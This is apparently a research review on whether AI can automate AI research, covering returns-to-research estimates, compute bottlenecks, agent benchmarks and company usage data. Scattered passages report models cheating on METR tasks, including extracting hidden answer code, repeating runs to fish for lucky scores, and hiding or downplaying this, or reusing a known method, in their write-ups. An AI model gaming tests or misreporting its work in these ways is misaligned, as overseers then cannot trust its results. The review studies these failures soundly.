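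They therefore tried a different measure, based on OpenAI's staff and compute after November 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of the research budget, and assumed efficiency was tripling each year. These figures give an *r* of about 0.96, meaning that efficiency doubled slightly less often than the weighted combination of staff and compute. People cite this same company-level growth as evidence of an approaching explosion.

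Full automation would multiply the labour but not the chips. If each input can partly replace the other, in the simplest form economists use (Cobb–Douglas), then only labour's weight of one third counts towards the loop. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide all their estimates by three, which puts every one below 1, even the estimate for language models, which falls from 1.89 to 0.63.

### Whether researchers can make up for scarce compute

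Dividing by three is a compromise between two extremes. Researchers with little compute might get nearly as far by designing better experiments, or they might be stuck until they can run more. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to use the companies' past spending to find out which is closer to the truth.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how readily a company switches between the two when their relative price changes. If it is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute, and the usual condition for an explosion applies, which is that *r* must exceed 1. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps research effort, however many automated researchers the company runs. Progress can then accelerate only if ideas get easier to find as software improves.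 They think this is implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough for an explosion.

The study used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with estimates of wages, the rental price of chips, the number of employees and research compute for each. Compute per employee rose a lot as compute became cheaper relative to labour. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which makes labour and compute good substitutes.

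They then changed the unit from raw compute to experiments of nearly frontier size, which need more chips every year. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments, probably because they could not do without them. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

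The same spending records therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how an experiment is defined. Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions, though they have better data for the one that uses raw compute. But if that version were correct, adding the size of the training runs to the calculation should not have changed the result, and it changed the result drastically.

The result for frontier experiments has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute for most companies and years, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments that a company can run, which is the quantity whose effect they wanted to measure. They warn that the estimate could be "badly wrong" if the proportion changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite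 another estimate for the same company and year, in which about 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research, but the gap is so large that there is little reason to trust the assumption of a constant one-third.

We cannot tell from the companies' accounts whether limited compute would stop the feedback loop, because prices do not show how well small experiments predict what works in large models.

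### Gains that depend on scale

Even the threefold yearly gain may be misleading. According to the 2024 estimate, algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for that gain by training small language models with and without individual inventions from the period and measuring how much compute each invention saved.

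Most of the inventions tested saved little training compute, usually less than half. Together they made training 7.9 times more efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains, so their effects partly overlapped. Adding other studies' estimates for untested inventions still left the total gain for small models below 100 times.

Most of the missing progress depended on scale. Before 2017, many language models used a design called the LSTM, which processes text one step at a time. The transformer, the design behind today's models, then replaced it. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about eightfold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the compute that developers used in 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold. A second change, a better balance between model size and training data,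 also helps more in large models.

Extending these trends to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of that gain, measured logarithmically. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

This biases *r* upward, because the historical estimates count some of the gains from larger training runs as better software, and a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without larger runs. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this work implies software progress of about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. Dividing these rates by the growth in OpenAI's staff gives an *r* of about 1.1 at frontier scale and 0.5 at small scale.

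The lower figure is probably too pessimistic for a frontier company. Even if it never bought another chip, it would keep its enormous existing stock, so it could use any algorithm that works at its present scale. It would lose only the extra benefit its algorithms would have gained from larger runs. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), a tiny fraction of the size of a modern model, so the calculation for 2023 relies heavily on extrapolation. And 3,360 is still well short of 22,000, so either the list of inventions is incomplete or the original estimate was too high.

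Cunningham and colleagues accept that the usual way of measuring algorithmic progress is wrong, but they explain the pattern differently. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. A company that expected no more chips would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of a fixed amount of compute, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. There is no historical evidence of how well that search would go, because no frontier company has had to rely on it.

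### How much a better model must speed up research

Cunningham and colleagues take a different approach, starting with what new models do for the people who use them. In their feedback loop, a more capable model increases research effort, more effort raises algorithmic efficiency, and higher efficiency makes the next model more capable. Multiplying the elasticities of these three links gives the ratio of the next capability gain to the original one. If the ratio is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one.

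They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. They compare models trained with different amounts of compute and find that doubling compute adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same, so one more point requires about 15% more efficiency. They also take *r* to be 1, which means that 15% more efficiency requires 15% more research effort. The loop sustains itself if one more point of capability raises research productivity by at least about 15%.

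Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported working about four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold speedup over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, so each point of capability currently speeds up work enough to produce about 0.6 of another point.

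This looks comfortably below the threshold, but it depends on several rough assumptions. The fourfold figure is the engineers' own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely too high. It also comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the speedup and the 16 points are not for the same model. Research also needs compute, so faster engineers do not raise total research effort in proportion. All this suggests that the true return was below 9%.

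The margin may be smaller than it appears, because the 9% is an average over more than a year of rapid change. Cunningham and colleagues believe the return is rising, so the latest models may contribute more per point than the average.

The threshold is also only as reliable as the assumption that *r* is 1. That value was chosen because efficiency and research effort both seemed to triple each year, but without knowing how companies divide their spending or counting the recent surge in compute for running AI agents. If *r* were 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's value for language models, the threshold would be about 8%, and a 9% return would already exceed it. If *r* were 0.5, the threshold would be about 31%. The calibration is useful because it turns an abstract condition into something a company could measure, but it is weak evidence that the loop is not yet sustaining itself.

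### Capability and efficiency together

In Tadepalli's model, capability and efficiency each have their own version of *r*, and an explosion requires both values to exceed 1.

He estimates efficiency growth as a weighted average of four measures of yearly progress. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of running models at a fixed level of performance, which determines how many automated researchers a company can afford. The rest goes to progress in pretraining, progress in image classification, and the scale-independent part of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured. The average is about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at the frontier companies grew about 2.4-fold, so the returns are 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Counting experimental compute as part of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill do for OpenAI, would have lowered the figure to 0.80.

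Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli starts from METR's measurements of time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of the growth to software. He then uses the time people needed for METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. He estimates the returns to capability at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

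That looks well above 1, but the 60% comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli had fitted all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling would automate about 30% of the remaining work, and the returns would be about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring. A research project that takes months and has no agreed measure of success may differ from these tasks in more than length.

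Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from ranges meant to span the published evidence. In 49% of them, both returns exceeded 1 and there was an explosion. Only the efficiency return did not exceed 1 in 37%, only the capability return did not in 7%, and neither did in the remaining 7%.

The 49% is the share of combinations that lead to an intelligence explosion if the model is correct and the ranges are reasonable. Tadepalli says it should not be read as the probability of an explosion. He had to choose the ranges and the weights behind them. The share rises from 0% when efficiency progress is in the slowest fifth of its range to 85% when it is in the fastest fifth. The result is near half mostly because the central estimate for efficiency is near 1 and its interval is wide.

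The 49% figure also omits limits on experimental compute, which could make an explosion less likely, and AI systems that choose research directions better than any human, which could make one more likely. It does not apply to a world in which AI does all the research. A more robust result is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the draws.

### Comparing the estimates

| Study | Estimate | Needed for acceleration | Assumption that matters most |
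|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, papers | *r* from 1.2 to 1.9 | Above 1 | Papers track research effort |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI data | *r* of about 0.96 | Above 1 | Labour and compute grow together |
| Whitfill and Wu | Elasticity of 2.58 or −0.10 | Above 1, as well as *r* above 1 | Whether experiments must grow with frontier runs |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 9% more productivity per point | 15% | *r* is 1 |
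| Tadepalli | Returns of 1.07 and 3.45 | Both above 1 | Experiments do not run short of compute |

The clustering around 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of these studies use the same threefold rate of algorithmic progress or the same growth in OpenAI's staff, and Whitfill and Wu are also among Cunningham's co-authors. An error in the shared data would move several estimates at once. Computer chess provides a partial check because it has the best record of progress, with engine ratings that track software quality continuously. Language models have no such record. An earlier study that Tadepalli cites found an *r* of 0.83 for chess engines, with an interval from about 0.53 to 1.12. That result does not support a high *r*, though chess programs may be a poor guide to general AI.

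The known biases in estimates of *r* run in both directions. Scale dependence and the need for experiments both suggest that returns would be lower with fixed hardware than they were while hardware was growing. Chan and colleagues point out that most estimates omit gains from post-training and better tools, which would raise *r*, and that counting researchers may understate the contribution of more capable ones. On balance, the historical data favour a modest *r* if compute stays fixed, perhaps somewhat below 1, but they are too poor to exclude an explosion. They give much less support to the idea that full automation would make an explosion inevitable.

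In Tadepalli's model, knowing the true rate of efficiency gains would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all five other inputs together. Companies could supply much of the missing data by publishing the training compute of their models since 2024 and by measuring efficiency gains at several scales. Cunningham and colleagues also found no public data on what companies spend on running AI agents for research, the input that automation increases fastest.

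Tadepalli's ranking omits experimental compute only because his model does. If new ideas need tests of nearly frontier size, the loop stalls even with a high *r*, so whether they do may be the more valuable thing to learn. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much progress each group makes. They also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small runs keep working in large ones, but this is expensive at the largest scales, where one trial can cost as much as a frontier model. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper start, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both.

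## Experiments that give AI agents research to do

Historical data describe research done by people, so to find out how much AI systems can do themselves, researchers give an agent a research task and compare its result with what people have achieved. In some tasks the agent only has to make a given program faster, while in others it has to answer the question behind an unpublished paper. Agents do much better at speeding up programs.

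### Raising a known score

METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, gave AI agents and human experts the same seven machine-learning engineering problems under time limits. The agents did better than the experts under short time limits and worse under long ones.

Agents have since become very good at short problems of this kind. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup, but might have got much further with more time, so we can't conclude that the model is 13 times as good as the researcher. The 52-fold speedup also implies that the original program cannot have had much expert tuning.

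Agents can also rerun other people's research. CORE-Bench tests whether they can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and close to 100% fifteen months later.

Improving something that experts have already tuned is harder. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the shortest time. METR (2026) started agents from the 78th record, which took under 86 seconds. It wanted to find their "expenditure horizon", the amount an agent can spend before a person with the same budget would have made more progress. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each further 1% improvement.

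After spending more than $10,000 on six runs, METR estimated expenditure horizons of between $0 and $3,000. The apparent progress made by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR timed their final programs again, because training times vary a little from run to run and the two models had only picked out lucky results. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though METR thinks the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the best models' changes.

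An agent that beats a person on a budget of $1,000 may not double its gain if a company runs it twice. METR explains this with a comparison to apple-picking. Agents can find only certain types of improvement, so the first run picks the fruit within reach and leaves little for the next. People work more slowly but can keep finding improvements. If agents could find every type of improvement that people can, at no greater cost, people would not overtake them at any budget, and this kind of research would count as automated.

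The dollar figures are rough because the price of human progress comes from two interviews and an AI system's guesses about the effort behind past records. Training on the speedrun would make the models look better than they are, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose whether they do this. On the other hand, METR tested agents working alone, and a person directing an agent might do better than either would alone.

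Post-training a model involves more decisions than speeding up a script. PostTrainBench gives agents several small language models and a fixed amount of time to improve the models' scores. According to the online summary *AI R&D Automation*, the best agents of early 2026 achieved an improvement of 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions that people had tuned. In July, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained its smaller product model, Luna, from what The Decoder called a fairly underspecified prompt. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) still rates Sol's AI self-improvement capability below "High", the lower of the two danger levels in the company's safety framework.

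### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates a time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures each task's difficulty by how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

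The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. A model's even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people who set the human times were new to each task, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new employee than for someone who knows the project.

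METR's suite also has too few long tasks to measure the newest models well. It warns that any estimate above 16 hours is unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol added a different problem, because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated its time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
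|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The usual rule probably gives too low a number, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. For Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) did not try to calculate a time horizon. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that they could not establish an upper limit.

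In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's results from a new suite with much longer tasks. The best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length has been doubling every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). So the exponential trend has continued past the old ceiling, at least for tasks with checkable answers.

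### Weak models supervising strong ones

In April 2026, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on an open problem in safety research, whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Safety researchers study this because people may someday have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with each other. They scored 97%, while two human researchers scored 23%.

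These percentages are shares of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of questions right and the strong model, trained on correct answers, gets 80%. Recovering 23% of the gap then means getting about 65% right, and recovering 97% means about 79%. On this problem, the agents therefore almost removed the need for correct answers.

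The comparison with humans is uneven because the agents had far more working time. The two researchers spent about a week on the problem, or some 80 hours in total if they worked ordinary weeks. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used roughly $18,000 of compute. They could fit those hours into a few days by running in parallel, and a company in a hurry may care only about how many days the work takes. But the experiment does not show how much the researchers would have achieved with ten times the hours.

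The method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. This matters more than the unequal hours, because the research was meant to find a way to supervise powerful models. Hundreds of hours spent raising a single score may have produced a method too closely suited to the test, though a method that people had found in small models might have failed in the same way. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Anthropic describes the project as open-ended research, and the agents did design every experiment themselves. But they could check at any time whether an idea had worked, which is not possible in most research.

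### Inventing a method that people had found

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which the agent also chooses the idea. Epoch AI picked a recent paper that the models had never seen, which introduced SDPO, a post-training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It then gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong older method and 3,000 hours of GPU time each, without internet access, and asked for a new technique that would outperform the older method.

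On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only the permitted part of the method. Even that part seems to have come from existing work that Sol knew about. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models overstated their results. When they got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described the runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Fable 5's write-up barely mentioned these runs, and Sol's left them out. A company would need people to check such research before using it, which would use up some of the time the agents save.

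Newer models did better, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without saying so. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. No model matched the original paper, not even Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. So agents with excellent scores on well-defined engineering tasks can still fail to carry out a research idea they are given.

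The test is demanding because Epoch AI chose a paper that had succeeded, and most human researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours would not have found SDPO either. Successful papers are still the right comparison for a feedback loop that has to keep finding improvements. However, the test covers only one paper, and Fable 5 may be a poor guide to Anthropic's best systems because Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

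### Answering the question of an unpublished paper

Some research has no score that an agent can try to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the agents' work. One paper was about how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and further credits for experiments. They had to produce a paper good enough for NeurIPS, one of the top machine learning conferences.

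The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, debugged rented computers that kept crashing, and compiled finished papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had made predictions about this wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The reviewers also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

Both papers were still clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small tests on made-up or hand-picked data, then wrote papers about the negative results. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, the agent tried some signals from inside the model and, when those didn't work, concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "huge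 leap".

The two agents had access to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that human reviewers later found, and an agent's own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started over. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. GPT-5.5 also stopped early on PostTrainBench, and somebody had to tell it to continue each time.

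Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether their own setup had caused the poor result. Sol found a better dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. Its paper again made no new contribution.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely, which they disclose. None of this is likely to have turned good papers into clear rejections, since the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections. The agents had to submit something, so they could not simply report that they had failed. The original authors had worked for months and used far more compute,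 although the agents had only one of their questions to answer and did not use the budget they had.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments in their final papers. This may differ from Epoch AI's result because the tasks were different. Repeating a run until it does well by chance helps an agent that has to raise a score, but does little for one that has to persuade a reviewer.

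### A paper that passed peer review

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026), published in *Nature* in March, seems to report the opposite result. The AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers, produced a manuscript that passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference.

A workshop is much easier to get into than the conference itself, and this one accepted 70% of submissions. The AI Scientist's developers submitted three papers, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Three average submissions would have produced about two acceptances. Peer review is also noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated. The AI Scientist did show that a system could go from an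 idea to an acceptable manuscript without people doing the steps in between, using models that are now old. But agents that produce papers cheaply can submit many of them, so one acceptance is weak evidence of how often they do good research.

### Trials of people working with AI

Companies can use people and agents together, and much of the current speedup presumably comes from people who use agents. The best way to measure this speedup is to randomize access to AI. METR did this in 2025 with experienced open-source developers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI tools for each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although they believed the tools had made them faster. This result is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speedup, but it comes from the tools of early 2025 and is weak evidence about today's agents.

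METR (2026) reported in February that it had trouble repeating the trial because AI tools had improved and many developers no longer wanted to work without them, even for part of the time. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Developers could choose which tasks to enter in the study, and some held back tasks they would have hated to do by hand. If AI helps most with those tasks, the trial underestimates its benefit.

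METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, gave all participants AI and the same task, so they had no tasks to hold back from the study. They had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which was released about four months after Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took roughly 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

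That is a big gain between two models released so close together. Because the comparison was with an older model, the speedup over working without AI could be much larger. But the task was the kind that suits agents best, with a single number to improve and quick feedback. A researcher who spends a third of the week on such tasks would save only about 15% of the week. METR's design could also measure the speedup on less well-defined work if someone found a fair way to score it.

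### Whether research judgement is catching up

The usual summary of these experiments, that agents can execute research but lack judgement, is roughly right. But agents can come up with decent ideas, and they sometimes fail to implement a method they already know. They are weakest at deciding what a disappointing result means. A good researcher can tell whether an idea was wrong or the test was too small, and when to give up on a whole approach. Agents do not need this skill when an automatic score gives the answer. Developers can also use such scores to train models by reinforcement learning, which is much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm.

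Some evidence suggests that AI judgement is improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared each answer with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic deliberately chose moments when people had gone wrong, so these percentages do not show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. The increase is more informative, though it depends on Claude judging the answers of Claude models fairly. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems can in some situations predict better than experts which research ideas will work.

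The newest results are less encouraging. In METR's November suite, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR tested Mythos 5 on an open-ended research task in June, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

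Epoch AI has been testing models on its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra an average score of 65% in October. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested both models' successors and four other models, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. A model that scores 65% can still save a lot of work if its mistakes are easy to find, but in research they often are not.

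Judgement could improve quickly if developers found a way to train it. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI reviewer of research could supply the score that such training lacks. Their AI reviewers kept rejecting bad papers, but the agents never wrote a good one, so nobody knows whether the reviewers would have recognised it. The reviewers could easily be tested on the many good and bad papers that people have written.

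The feedback loop may not need much of this judgement. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of raising known scores. If it is mostly raising known scores, agents can already do a large part of the work. But some gains in known scores are very expensive to check. A better way of post-training a model, or of running it more cheaply, may take only hours to test, whereas METR notes that a new pretraining method may need a test costing millions of dollars. Researchers therefore have to decide which results from small experiments to trust, which can be hard. Anthropic's supervision method, for example, worked in small models but did not transfer cleanly to large ones.

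## Records of AI use inside the leading companies

Company records cover the actual work of building frontier models, while experiments give agents one task at a time outside the organisations that do this work. The records measure four things, each of which can affect the next: how much people use AI, how much code and how many experiments they produce, how much faster research goes, and how fast the models improve. A large gain in one does not necessarily produce a large gain in the next. The records are also observational. The companies were gaining staff and chips while their agents improved, and none has published a comparison with similar researchers who worked without AI.

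### How much of the work agents do

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's June essay. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) takes its figure of more than 90% from a securities filing. The share can't rise much further, so it will soon stop being informative. It is also the same whether an engineer dictates every function or states a goal and comes back the next day.

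Another Anthropic figure comes closer to measuring that difference. Chan and colleagues report that the share of research and development work that Claude completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models rated the work, and they may be too generous to a similar model, though constant generosity would distort the level more than the increase. A bigger problem is that Claude also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April it shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Projects like this raise Claude's share even if people still do everything they did before.

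OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how long AI agents run. By mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time was less than the time people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference (the running of finished models) a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. These figures partly fill a gap that Cunningham and colleagues had noted in the public data, but without a total they do not show how OpenAI divides its research budget. Running time is also not equivalent to labour, because an agent can spend hours on an approach that fails or finish in minutes what would take a person a day.

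OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. Writing code was the largest category in January and has grown since, as have technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning is still a very small share of the output. This fits the experiments in which agents carried out research well but judged it poorly. However, a plan takes far fewer words than a program, so counting words understates how much planning matters.

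People still have to steer AI agents. In the six months to July, they intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished unaided rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to the Chinese outlet 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026).

Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of its most open-ended tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another Claude. "Open-ended" means something different here than it does for the rejected papers that Kirgis and colleagues describe, so the two results may not conflict. In Anthropic's example, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the responsible setting in about two hours. The engineer had given Claude very little information, but success was easy to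 verify because the jobs would stop crashing.

### Why more code need not mean more progress

Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Infobae puts the figure for the third quarter at more than 45 times. Unless the two figures measure different things, merged code per engineer rose more than fivefold in about three months. It is hard to believe that productivity rose that much, and Anthropic had already said that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the true gain.

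*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at an ordinary software company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise, so the extra code was not simply bad. But developers who must produce twice as many pull requests can make each one smaller. Anthropic says it does not reward staff for lines of code, which removes one reason to inflate that count.

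Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). People still have to decide what to build, review the code and make it work with other software. AI research involves similar steps, plus experiments that need chips. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up with what Claude writes.

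Still, an increase this large probably reflects some real gain. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that individual researchers at Anthropic became more than twice as productive. As an illustration, suppose coding is a third of the job, people divide their time as before, and the two kinds of work combine in the Cobb–Douglas form that Ho and Whitfill used for labour and compute. Eight times as much code then raises total output by a factor of 8^(1/3), or 2. With 45 times as much code, the factor is about 3.6. Both results assume that the extra code is as useful as the old code, which the study of releases gives reason to doubt.

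OpenAI's record of experiments has a different weakness. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a new high in August, but the company's compute had also grown a lot, which may explain the increase. The decline in requests for technical help may be better evidence. Researchers now post less often in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for such help. Attendance has also fallen at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team has stopped holding them so that it can work on other improvements. Nobody was trying to reduce these numbers, and the declines suggest that agents save researchers time on troubleshooting.

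### How much faster researchers say they work

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without AI, on projects they would have been doing anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Respondents to a METR survey gave lower figures, roughly 1.4 to 2 times.

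There is little reason to trust the exact values of these numbers, because developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the survey's small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9% per point of capability, against a threshold of 15%, also relies on the fourfold figure.

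Informal self-reports at Anthropic have since risen to about 12 times with the company's internal models, according to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic. That investigation offers a way to test such claims against the models themselves.

### Progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled

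METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main result. Scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

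The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other reasonable analysis choices, and falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR says this gap may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The index also consists largely of tasks with clear answers, so it could have accelerated without a matching gain in harder, less clearly defined work.

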